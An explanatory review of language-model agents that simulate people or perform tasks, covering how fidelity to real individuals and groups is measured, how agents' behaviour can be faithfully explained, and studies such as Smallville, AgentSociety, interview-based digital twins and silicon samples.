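# Language-model agents that simulate people or carry out tasks: how faithful they are and how they can be explained

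## What language-model agents do, and what fidelity and explanation mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. Some agents stand in for people: they answer survey questions, play economic games or pose as customers. Others are task agents, which write software, search the web or handle bookings for someone, usually by operating software tools. Researchers want to know whether a simulated person behaves as the real one would, and why an agent of either kind acted as it did. These two questions need different evidence, and researchers can answer one well and the other badly.

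### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one of the more likely options, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer piece by piece. The choice is usually partly random, so the same input can produce different answers.

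Developers set the function's adjustable numbers, its weights, in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning is further training, either on a smaller, chosen body of data, such as a few thousand people's survey answers, or with rewards for outputs that human raters prefer. Most widely used models get their manner from the second kind of fine-tuning, which aims to produce a helpful assistant. This matters for simulation because a useful and compliant model is not necessarily a good model of how people decide, as Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*.

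The prompt is the text that the model receives as input when someone uses it. It does not change the model's weights. Many current models also produce intermediate text before they answer, which their developers call a chain of thought and this report calls written reasoning. Developers train models to produce it because it improves answers on hard problems, but that improvement does not establish that it also explains them.

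A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the calling program puts back into the prompt, so it is not an agent on its own. *Phronix* (2026) concludes that memory and reliability have to come from the loop around the model, which is run by software that engineers call the harness. The harness assembles the prompt, carries out the action the model proposes, stores the result and prompts the model for the next step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model and harness that together pursue a goal in a closed loop with their surroundings and revise their behaviour as results come in. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers a single question and a script that runs the same steps whatever happens.

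*ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, gave the loop a now familiar form. Its prompts led a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation from the environment. A thought is text that changes nothing outside the program but stays in the prompt, where it can influence every later step.

One complete run of an agent is a trajectory. In the notation of Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, it is the sequence

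$$(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. For most agents the state is little more than the text that has accumulated so far, together with any notes that the harness has saved. The trace is the stored log of a trajectory, and it can be poorer than the trajectory itself. A log may hold every tool call and still omit the exact prompt that the harness assembled at step 4, and an ordinary log holds nothing of the arithmetic inside the model.

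### A survey respondent and a flight booking

The first example, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An invented participant, Ruth, will illustrate the study's procedure. Ruth talks for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer, which asks a fixed list of questions about her life and views and adds its own follow-up questions. She then fills in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. Later, a program puts her interview transcript in a prompt with up to four of the survey questions and instructs the model to answer as Ruth. The prompt does not include her own answers to those questions.

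A program that answers in place of a survey participant is a simulated respondent. Because this one uses data about a single real woman and should answer as she would, it is also a digital twin. The description of Ruth in the prompt is the persona, whether it runs to one line ("a 58-year-old woman from Ohio") or to the whole transcript. (Park and colleagues themselves reserve the word for a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves.)

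Ruth's simulation is about as short as a trajectory can be. The state $s_0$ is the persona, the instruction and the questions, and the action $a_0$ is a set of chosen answers. The run then ends. Other simulated participants repeat the loop many times. In the experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, agents play a repeated game in which each chooses to cooperate with its neighbours or exploit them, and every new prompt summarises the neighbours' choices and the payoffs from the previous round.

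The flight example comes from *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024). A customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The agent's prompt includes a written airline policy. The agent can access the airline's database only through a set of tools, which are small programs that read or alter it. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the airline tools in a later version of the test, including `get_reservation_details`, `update_reservation_flights`, `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`.

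In one possible correct run, the state $s_0$ contains the policy, the list of tools and the customer's request. The policy, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces, requires the agent to obtain a user number and a reservation number before it modifies anything, so $a_0$ is a message requesting both, and $o_0$ is the customer's reply. Action $a_1$ is a call to `get_reservation_details`, and $o_1$ is the booking record, which shows a basic economy fare. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the agent should not use the tool for changing flights, even though it is available. Instead, $a_2$ is a message that declines the change and offers to cancel the booking and make a new one. If the customer accepts, the agent must ask for the reason for the cancellation. Before it updates the database, it must also "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation", according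 to the policy printed in *τ²-Bench* (2025). After the customer confirms, the agent calls `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`, and the run ends in $s_T$.

### What it means for a simulation to match a person

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the people it stands for. The word is empty until one says at which level the match should hold, and Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate three. They begin by splitting each answer in two. If $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $j$, then

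$$x_{ij} = m_j + d_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the item mean, the average human answer to that question, and $d_{ij}$ is the person's deviation from it. A simulation has fidelity at the level of the average if its mean answer to each question equals $m_j$. It has distributional fidelity if its answers also spread around the mean as human answers do, with the same shape. Individual fidelity requires in addition that each simulated person deviate from the mean as the real person does.

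A simulation can get the average and spread of a group's answers right while getting each person badly wrong. Suppose that on a ten-point scale Ruth answers 2 and her neighbour answers 8, while Ruth's twin answers 8 and the neighbour's twin answers 2. Ahn and colleagues make the same point by shuffling a simulation's predictions among the participants, which leaves the first two levels of fidelity intact and destroys the third. Shuffled twins are still useful to a pollster who wants the share of adults in favour of a law, but not to anyone who wants to know what Ruth thinks.

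Ruth herself is not perfectly consistent, which complicates the comparison. Test–retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later. Park and colleagues gave their participants the survey again after two weeks, an interval short enough that few attitudes should have changed. Answers still shift because some people were unsure the first time, some questions are poor measures, and views occasionally change. A program can't reasonably be expected to predict Ruth's answers better than she repeats them, so her own consistency has become the usual standard.

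How often a person's answers agree on a retest is a useful yardstick for a program that simulates them, but the program can exceed it. Suppose that on any given day Ruth answers yes to some question with probability 0.8, independently of what she said before. Two of her answers then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, while a program that always answers yes agrees with her 80% of the time. The program scores higher because it avoids the random variation in her second answer.

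Yao and colleagues judge the flight agent in *τ-bench* by whether it leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer what the customer needs to know. It wasn't built to resemble a particular clerk. Fidelity still matters because the customer is a simulated user, a language model following a script, and may not behave as real customers do.

### What it means to explain an agent

An explanation of an agent is an account of why it did what it did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and believes it shows how the program actually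 reached that forecast. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation, so it will fail to match the model's reasoning on some input. They consider it more useful to establish whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results.

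(One trap of vocabulary: in the literature on explanation, "fidelity" often means how well a simple stand-in model reproduces the decisions of the model it explains. Here it always means the match between a simulation and people.)

An agent can give the same answer as the person it simulates and still explain that answer unfaithfully. Suppose a survey asks whether people should need a police permit to buy a gun, and both Ruth and her twin are in favour. The twin's written reasoning cites the part of the interview where Ruth described her brother's hunting accident. This is a good reason, but it may have had no effect on the answer. Suppose researchers delete that passage, then the rest of the interview, and the model still answers "in favour" from her age and sex alone. The explanation was then probably unfaithful, because the model probably gives this answer for most people like her. This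 isn't certain, since the accident and her age and sex could each have been enough to produce the answer in the original run.

Now suppose the twin answers "opposed", and its written reasoning cites the rural county where Ruth lives. When the researchers replace the county with a city and change nothing else, the answer flips in run after run. The test supports the explanation well, but the simulation has failed. The failure is useful because the builders know where to look for its cause.

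Even a faithful explanation of the twin would not explain Ruth. In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the word "alienness" for a surface match with human behaviour that comes from mechanisms unlike human ones. One of their examples is that some very small language models do a form of addition using trigonometric identities, a correct method that no child uses. Alienness is a serious objection for a researcher who wants to learn from the twin how people form opinions, but a much weaker one for someone who only wants the forecast.

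The trace can provide part of the explanation for the flight agent's behavior. Suppose the agent refuses the change and gives the fare class as its reason. If the trace shows that it refused before looking up the booking, and the customer had not mentioned the fare, then the refusal cannot have been based on knowledge of this ticket's fare class, even if the stated reason turns out to be correct. A trace is better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them, because it records that the policy was in the prompt and that a refusal followed, but not which line of the policy, if any, made the difference. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's stated intentions, which they warn are self-reports, against its actual tool calls and their results.

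### Where the two lines of work come from

Social scientists simulated populations long before language models existed. In agent-based modelling, a researcher writes rules or equations for many simple agents and watches what they do together. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) surveys this method. In the economist Thomas Schelling's well-known model of segregation, agents of two groups occupy the squares of a grid, and each moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even a mild preference for neighbours of the same group can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Researchers could explain any agent's move by reading the rule, and they did not mistake the agents for actual residents.

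Replacing written rules with language models removed both of those advantages. Early work still simulated populations. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces the term "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who gave a model the backgrounds of real survey respondents and compared the opinions of whole subgroups. Later work created generative agents, which are simulated townspeople with memories and daily plans, and twins of particular people, such as Ruth. The field has also become more ambitious. Anthis and colleagues define its aim as producing data that researchers could use as if they had collected it from human subjects.

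Research on explanation in machine learning developed around programs that make one prediction at a time, such as whether an email is spam or a loan will default. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one near that case. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores each input feature's contribution to the prediction. Both suit a system that turns one input into one output, but an agent's mistakes can take several steps to become visible. If the flight agent accepts a wrong reservation number at $a_1$, nothing looks wrong until it cancels a stranger's booking at $a_5$. A list of the most influential words in the prompt at $a_5$ would at best point to the number, without showing how it got there.

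## How agents remember, plan and live in simulated societies

Ruth's twin only has to read a transcript and answer a few questions, but a simulated townsperson has to act for days, getting up, going to work, recognising a neighbour from yesterday and arriving at a party at the right hour. The agent's history soon becomes too long for the prompt, or long enough that the irrelevant parts crowd out the rest. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by storing the history outside the model and choosing a few pieces of it for each prompt. The paper set off the rapid growth of simulated societies that run on language models. Joon Sung Park later led the interview study behind Ruth's twin.

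The 25 agents live in Smallville, a town drawn like a simple video game, with a café, a college, a pharmacy and a park. Each agent starts as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program splits this paragraph at the semicolons and stores the pieces as John's first memories. At every step, the model (gpt-3.5-turbo, an early version of ChatGPT) writes a sentence about what each agent is doing, and ordinary game software moves a figure on the map to match. A statement like "Isabella invites Maria" is shorthand for this process.

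### The memory stream and retrieval

The memory stream is a list of everything an agent has come across. Each record holds a sentence in plain English and the times when the program created and last retrieved the record. Most records are observations, such as Isabella setting out pastries at the café where she works, or the refrigerator being empty.

When the model has to act or speak for Isabella, the program scores the records in her stream against her current situation:

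$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The general formula gives each term a weight, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

- **Recency** is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Each retrieval restarts the clock, so a memory that keeps coming up stays fresh.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the program creates the record. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
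- **Relevance** compares meanings. A language model turns the record and the current situation into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Relevance is the cosine of the angle between the two.

The program then rescales each term so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A record untouched for two days has a raw recency of about 0.79, which would barely count against it, but rescaling can lower that value to 0.

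Suppose Isabella is getting ready for the Valentine's Day party she wants to hold. One record says that she wiped the counter a few minutes ago, and another says that Maria agreed yesterday to help decorate. With invented but typical values, the scores are

$$\text{counter: } 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 \qquad \text{Maria: } 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1$$

If the prompt has room for only one of these memories, it will include Maria's promise. That result depends on the designers' choice of equal weights. If they had tripled the weight on recency, the counter would have scored higher, by 3.2 to 2.9.

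A memory affects what an agent does next only if the program retrieves it. When an interviewer asked Tom about Isabella's party, the program retrieved his plan to discuss the mayoral election with her there, but not his memory of hearing about the party. Tom answered that he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he knew what he had to talk about if there was.

### Reflection, planning and reaction

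Agents that rely only on raw observations give shallow answers. When asked whom he would spend an hour with, the simulated student Klaus chose his dorm neighbour Wolfgang, because his records contained more meetings with Wolfgang than with anyone else. The two often passed each other but hardly ever spoke.

Reflection adds more general statements to the stream. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it to write three questions that those records could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program uses each question as a search query, and the model writes conclusions from the retrieved records, citing the supporting records by number. The program stores each conclusion, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", with pointers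 to those records. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so the records form a tree with observations at the bottom. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

Planning keeps behaviour consistent over hours. A model that receives only Klaus's description and the time will send him to lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is reasonable at each of those times. To prevent this, the program gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and has it sketch the new day in five to eight parts. The model then breaks the sketch into hours, and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan goes into the memory stream, where the program can retrieve it like any other record.

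At each step the program also checks whether the agent should abandon its plan. For example, when John comes home and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John's stream holds about Eddy, including that he is composing a piece for a class and likes to walk while he thinks about music. It then queries the model on whether John should react, and the model outputs a suggestion that John ask Eddy about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation line by line, using each character's memories for his lines. Models produce the sentences, scores and embeddings, and the program does the rest.

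### What the Smallville evaluation measured

Park and colleagues first tested the agents individually. After two simulated days, they asked each one 25 questions about itself, its memories, its plans, its conclusions about other people and what it would do in an emergency such as a burning breakfast. One hundred human judges each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full program, three from versions without access to some or all of the memory stream, and one from a crowdworker who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which is related to the chess rating system. Two sources with equal ratings have an even chance of being ranked higher.

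| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without reflection, planning or observations | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory at all. The table is good evidence that each component makes the agents more believable, but weak evidence that the agents outdo people. The crowdworkers were improvising answers for a character whose life they had watched in a replay, and the paper presents them only as a check on basic competence.

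The second test followed the whole town. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her party. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents knew of Sam's candidacy and 13 knew of the party. The researchers checked each agent's claim to know by finding the conversation in its memory stream. The share of pairs who knew each other also rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party, five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

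None of these numbers has a human baseline. Nobody planted the same news in a real town of 25 people, so 13 could be far too many or far too few. The judges rated whether an answer convinced them, but a believable simulation, much like a plausible explanation, may not match the real thing. News may also have spread too easily in Smallville. Park and colleagues noticed that the agents were overly polite and cooperative, probably because the model was fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant. Neighbours who are always ready to chat will tend to pass on more news than real ones.

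### Drift from the persona

Isabella's agreeableness also changed her character. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. Neither fit her interests, but she rarely turned an idea down. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Researchers call it persona drift when an agent gradually departs from its original persona over a long run.

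*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and others that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggest this happens because the original instruction has less influence on the model's computation as the conversation gets longer. Smallville's program could also cause drift in another way. Its prompts describe Isabella using a summary that the program regenerates as her memories accumulate, so other people's suggestions can become part of the description of who she is.

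*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by interviewing the agent separately. Before each turn, a separate call gives the same model the persona, the conversation so far and a fixed set of questions about stable facts of the persona, and the answers never enter the conversation. Software compares the embeddings of these answers with those of the answers given at the start, and a growing distance indicates drift. This works better for facts such as an occupation than for opinions, because the score can't distinguish an error from the kind of change that people go through. A real café worker who spent two days among literature lovers might also pick up an interest in literature.

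How far a model drifts from its character seems to depend on both the topic and the length of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the default assistant character, rather than an assigned persona, through conversations of up to 15 turns. The character drifted only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on much longer coding sessions, one of them with 9,643 steps, and found substantial drift in some models and almost none in one. Harnesses often summarize a long history to save space, but this did not reliably restore the original character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an earlier finding that instructing agents to debate made their personas less stable, which is a particular problem for anyone simulating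 politics.

Fine-tuning may help agents maintain their personas. *Point of Order* (2025) found that, in simulated civic meetings, personas fine-tuned on meeting data deteriorated less between early and late turns than personas defined only in the prompt.

### From a town to a city

Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars simulating two days in Smallville with twenty-five agents, and *GenWorld* (2026) points out that twenty-five are too few to study a city. Larger simulations therefore use the language model less. *GenWorld* gives the example of MobileCity, which runs faster partly by switching off its language-model components when the population is large.

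AgentSociety, by Piao and colleagues, has run societies of more than 10,000 agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have used it to study the spread of inflammatory messages, polarisation, universal basic income and the effects of hurricanes. Each agent has an occupation, an income and a level of consumption, together with needs such as hunger, energy, safety and company that rise and fall during the day. The model receives the agent's location, the time, the weather, its emotions and its most pressing need, and writes a plan. For each trip it also picks a type of destination and a search radius. An ordinary formula then selects the actual place, with weight

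$$w_i = \frac{\rho_k}{d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to place $i$ and $\rho_k$ is the density of places in the surrounding ring. A place twice as far away gets a quarter of the weight. A successor, *CitySim* (2025), adds personas derived from real surveys, long-term goals and beliefs about places the agent has visited.

The resulting days look sensible. In *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) compared them with the recorded movements of people in Greater Paris, who carried GPS devices for a week, and in Shanghai, where a phone company's records covered ten days. They simulated about 500 agents in each region, with homes, workplaces and (for Paris) demographic details taken from real participants. CitySim's code is not public, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. For Shanghai they also compared two separate samples of 500 real people,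 to see how much error would arise by chance alone.

| Error in Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim (rebuilt) | Second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 8.73 | 3.97 | 0.48 |
| Time spent at a place (hours) | 4.79 | 36.39 | 0.26 |

The error is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift for their distribution to match the real one. CitySim's trips were more realistic than AgentSociety's, but its agents stayed at home far too long. In Paris, AgentSociety's agents tended to visit the right areas, but the busiest time was often 3 to 12 hours off. Both simulators reproduced the general pattern of human movement, with many short trips and few long ones.

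In the study, AgentSociety scored only 0.046 in Shanghai on a medium-sized grid, on a scale where 1 means identical flows of people between areas. The second sample of real people scored only 0.092, so much of the shortfall comes from comparing such small groups. The results cast doubt on simulated traffic, but because the study switched off contact between agents, they do not test what AgentSociety's users have found about polarisation.

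Contact between agents matters most in simulated social media. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (James He and colleagues, 2024) studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots and found that communities formed around a shared language and, among the English-speaking bots, around similar content. (James He works for Artificial Societies, a company in London.) The study compares the bots with people's general tendency to cluster with others like themselves, rather than with a particular human network. The bots could also cluster by language merely because a reply usually comes in the language of the post.

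Agents in OASIS, a simulator of platforms such as Reddit, have been compared more closely with people. An early like or dislike on a comment swayed later agents, as it does people. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) notes that the effect was stronger among the agents. Unplanned behaviour also appears in other simulations. *PAVE* (2026) cites an experiment by Ashery and others in which populations of agents settled on shared conventions, which a small hostile minority could then overturn.

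Evacuation planning has come closest to practical use. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with a university's emergency team. Their first prototype had 100 agents reacting to a lockdown message online. The emergency team rejected it because nobody could check it against how such messages had spread in reality. The researchers then turned to the annual graduation ceremony, which they could observe.

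The final version has about 13,000 agents, as many as attended the real event. Each receives official announcements, messages from its own group, and descriptions of its surroundings and the nearby crowd's movements. GPT-4.1 chooses each agent's destination and writes its messages to others, while a rule-based program handles the walking. An earlier version had only students and coordinators. At the 2025 ceremony, the researchers saw that more than half of the attendees were family and friends, and that the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. After they added families, the simulation showed crowding in the same parts of the stadium.

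In a simulated severe-weather alert, opening an unused exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the agents by 23%, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The university adopted two of the three resulting proposals, one on coordinator training and one on separate procedures for each type of emergency. The third, to open the exit, went to a feasibility review. The real-world check compared crowd patterns as people left on an ordinary day, so the 23% depends on the further assumption that the agents would also behave like people in an emergency.

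### Do accurate individuals make an accurate society?

A simulation can represent each person well and still get the group wrong, because small errors can grow as agents respond to one another. Suppose real residents pass a rumour on to 0.9 other people on average, and their simulated counterparts to 1.1. This difference would hardly show up in a test of individuals. Yet a rumour that starts with one real resident reaches about ten people in total, $1/(1-0.9)$, while a simulated one can keep growing until there is no one new to tell. So even if each agent in the interview-based simulation of 1,052 Americans answers surveys accurately, that doesn't show that a town of such agents would behave realistically. The title of the paper by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues indicates that the reverse also happens, with groups of agents cooperating as groups of people do without individual fidelity.

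Agent-based modelling had this problem long before language models. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make it worse because nobody can tell why a model produced a given output, and the same input may produce a different output next time. Models also often exaggerate the stereotypes of the groups they portray. And because they are trained on social-science literature, if simulated users split into echo chambers, the split may come from their interaction, or the model may be reproducing a pattern described in published studies.

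Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied only on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable. Most of the studies reported a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg compare this to drawing general conclusions from one case study. They estimate that one run with 100 agents cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on GPT-4.1. A modest exploration of two settings takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. The paper gives the second figure as half a million, which does not follow from its own prices. In a later essay, *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), Törnberg and Justus Uitermark connect the current enthusiasm to a long history of hopes for universal laws of society, going back to Auguste Comte.

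Defenders can answer that the older models were no better. Larooij and Törnberg themselves credit the new studies with some progress, since about half compare their results objectively with outside data. Simulations can also run with much less computing. *CityBehavEx* (2026), by the team behind the Paris and Shanghai test, uses established models of human movement and small fine-tuned models instead of calling a large language model at every step. It simulated 75 days for 100,000 agents in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, which makes repeated runs practical. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes other remedies, including rewording prompts to see whether a result holds and checking simulations against real data for both individuals and groups.

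In *CityReal*, Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) take a more direct approach by adjusting the agents' instructions until their decisions match observed population statistics. They argue that agents prompted with a few examples reproduce the language model's habits rather than the population's. They report a better match with real behaviour for both individuals and the city. Such a match is most convincing when the test data were not used to adjust the instructions.

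Researchers can also claim less for their simulations. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) built 3,200 agents from Canadian survey data and had them rate 20 policies from the national AI strategy. They say explicitly that the ratings are not estimates of public opinion, which is wise given that 99.5% of the support ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. Instead, they use the agents' explanations and debates to find conditions that a policy might have to meet, such as affordable participation. Larooij and Törnberg also see exploration and early theorising as perhaps the best use of these simulations.

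These replies work best for outcomes that people can observe, like traffic or how a crowd leaves a stadium. Santos and colleagues could find AgentSociety's errors because records of real trips exist. There is often no such record to check a simulation of a society with a universal basic income, and people are most tempted to use simulations for questions of that kind.

### Whether readable memories explain a group outcome

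An agent's memories are in plain English, which helps explain how news spreads through a simulated society. Park and colleagues could follow the party invitation from record to record and draw the path by which it reached 12 other agents. The records show who told whom, but not why 13 agents knew about the party in the end rather than 5 or 20. That could depend on the layout of the café, how polite the model's dialogue is, the retrieval weights or chance.

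To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one of them and rerun the town several times. Park and colleagues didn't do this. Their versions without reflection or planning answered interview questions from memories that the full program had already collected, because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. The study therefore shows how reflection affects an agent's answers, but not how it affects the spread of news.

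The cause of an agent's behavior may also be something that no agent's memory would record. The original AgentSociety did not log prompts, responses or the places agents visited. Santos and colleagues added these logs because they noticed that a hungry agent could end up anywhere on the map, even somewhere far away that had nothing to do with food. The fault was in the software that chose destinations, so the agent's plan would have shown only a sensible decision to go and eat.

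The evacuation study is a better example of how to explain a group outcome. Li and colleagues compared the same alert with the extra exit open and closed, and the difference is evidence that the exit speeds up the simulated evacuation. The exit was near where students and families blocked one another, which suggests how it helps. It also helped during a simulated bomb threat, except when the threat was near that exit.

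## How an agent is made to imitate a particular person

John Lin, the pharmacist in Smallville, is a fictional character. An agent that stands in for a real person needs information about that person. Its builders can give it a few demographic facts, a paragraph the person has written, the person's answers to other survey questions or a long interview with them. They can also fine-tune the model itself on human answers.

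### Silicon samples

The silicon sample was the first method and the cheapest. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) built one by turning the recorded background of each person in several American surveys into a short first-person backstory. In one backstory, the speaker says he is conservative, a strong Republican, white and male. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, then continued the text.

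Using real backgrounds solves one particular problem. GPT-3 learned from the internet, and the people who write there are not a cross-section of American voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the share of votes in the population is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

The model supplies only $P(V\mid B)$, its prediction of how someone with background $B$ votes. The survey supplies $P(B)$, the actual mix of backgrounds. Weighting the predictions by this mix corrects for, for example, an excess of young men in the training text, but not for errors in the model's predictions about young men.

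Argyle and colleagues recorded the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name after the words "In 2016, I voted for". The average probability of a Trump vote was 43.2%, while 47.7% of the survey's respondents had voted for him. For the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training data ended, the average probability was 47.2% and the actual share was 41.2%. The simulated vote matched the respondent's own vote in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the election.

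The backstories included each person's party and ideology, so most of the accuracy probably came from partisans voting for their own party's candidate. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned to neither party, where a coin toss would get about half right. Argyle and colleagues wrote that their results did not imply that the model could simulate a specific individual.

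Their broader evidence about groups includes another test, in which 2,873 people read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Survey respondents wrote some of the lists and GPT-3 wrote the others. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They also guessed the writer's party well above chance, correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's.

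Such checks are still necessary with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4 and found that both gave samples that differed meaningfully from human ones.

### Five descriptions of the same people

Park and colleagues tested richer inputs by simulating the same 1,052 American adults five times. The 2026 version of their paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and replaces the results they obtained in 2024 with GPT-4o. (The figure of 85% in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) comes from the older version, and expresses accuracy as a share of the participants' own consistency.)

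The first prompt for each person contained only their age, gender, race, ideology and party. The second contained the paragraph they wrote about themselves. The third contained their answers to the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, except those the model had to predict. The fourth contained the interview, and the fifth combined the interview with the survey answers.

The automated interviewer asked 99 scripted questions about topics including the participant's life story, money, health, policing and religion. It also asked about 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study, so Park and colleagues could not have designed it to suit their tests. Some of its questions still duplicated survey items, such as whether the participant was born in the United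 States. The researchers removed 27 such items and scored the simulations on the remaining 150. The interview-based simulations were 3 points more accurate on the full set than on these 150 items.

| Source of the predicted answers | Correct survey answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer every time | 59.3% |
| Self-written persona | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
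| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned smaller model | 75.2% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Agents given a person's age, sex, race and politics scored only about one point higher than a program that always chooses the most common answer. Agents given self-written personas did no better, perhaps because people introduce themselves by describing their family and hobbies, and few survey questions concern either. The combined input closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer's score and the participants' own consistency.

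Some of the benefit of survey answers may be temporary. Participants gave those answers in the same session as the ones the model had to predict, so a passing mood or a habit of choosing middle options could affect both. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against answers participants gave two weeks later, the survey-based simulations fell to 67.7% and the interview-based ones only to 68.5%. The combined input still scored highest, at 70.7%.

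The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights. Park and colleagues trained it on some participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on other participants. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographic facts in the prompt, the fine-tuned model reached just 62.2%, so training on other people's answers did not make up for a prompt with little information about the person.

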